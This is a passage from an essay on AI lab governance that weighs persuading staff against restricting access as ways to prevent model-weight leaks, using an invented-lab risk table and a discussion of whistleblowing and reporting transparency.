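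Staff could also have a formal say in decisions to withhold a model. A lab might hold an anonymous advisory vote, publish the result internally and require executives to answer the main objections. Dissenters would then learn what their colleagues think. But employees who own equity have a financial reason to keep a valuable model private, and people outside the company, who may have the most to fear from its power, would have no vote. A committed opponent of monopoly could therefore reasonably find the result unconvincing.

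### Consent or control?

Labs can try to reduce leaks by persuading staff that the secrecy is justified, or by making leaks harder to carry out. The case for persuasion draws on research showing that employees follow rules more readily when they consider them legitimate. Persuasion can also build trust, and people who trust their employer are more likely to report problems, including security ones.

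The objection is that one committed dissenter can leak even if everyone else accepts the secrecy. Persuasion may also work best on the people least likely to leak. Suppose that 18 of the 20 opponents in the earlier invented lab each have a 0.1 percent chance of trying to leak the weights in a given year, while the other two, who are more committed, each have a 4.1 percent chance. As before, half of all attempts succeed.

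| Change at the lab | Yearly risk of a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Ten of the 18 milder opponents change their minds | 4.4% |
| The lab cuts access from 200 people to 20, regardless of opinion | 0.5% |
| Two of the milder opponents become committed | 8.7% |

In the second row, the lab halves the opposition but barely reduces the risk. Cutting access reduces the risk much more, even though it changes nobody's mind. The last row supports the case for consent, since a lab that treats critics harshly could turn mild opponents into committed ones.

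The argument for strict limits is stronger for model weights, because a leak is irreversible and few employees need to copy the files. A lab can also require two people to approve any transfer, so that a dissenter would need a partner. These limits make the lab only slightly less open with its staff if it explains them and applies them to executives too.

A lab is safer when many employees can see information about risk and argue about it. If only 20 people can read a worrying test result, fewer people can notice that the test was flawed or that managers have ignored the result. Close monitoring of messages can also stop staff from consulting outside experts, even when they have permission. After OpenAI dismissed her, Jasmine Wang wrote that anyone there who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to KJZZ. OpenAI disputes this, but employees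 who believe her may keep quiet, which could hide the dangers that evaluators are there to find.

Nobody has published evidence on how large this effect is at AI labs, or on whether reporting policies and outside evaluators make staff less likely to leak. Outsiders cannot count how many employees use internal reporting channels, because the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires go to officers and directors. A lab could publish the number of reports it receives and how many led to a change. It could also let an outside group survey staff anonymously before and after a reform, asking whether they think the company is right to keep its secrets and whether they would feel safe objecting.
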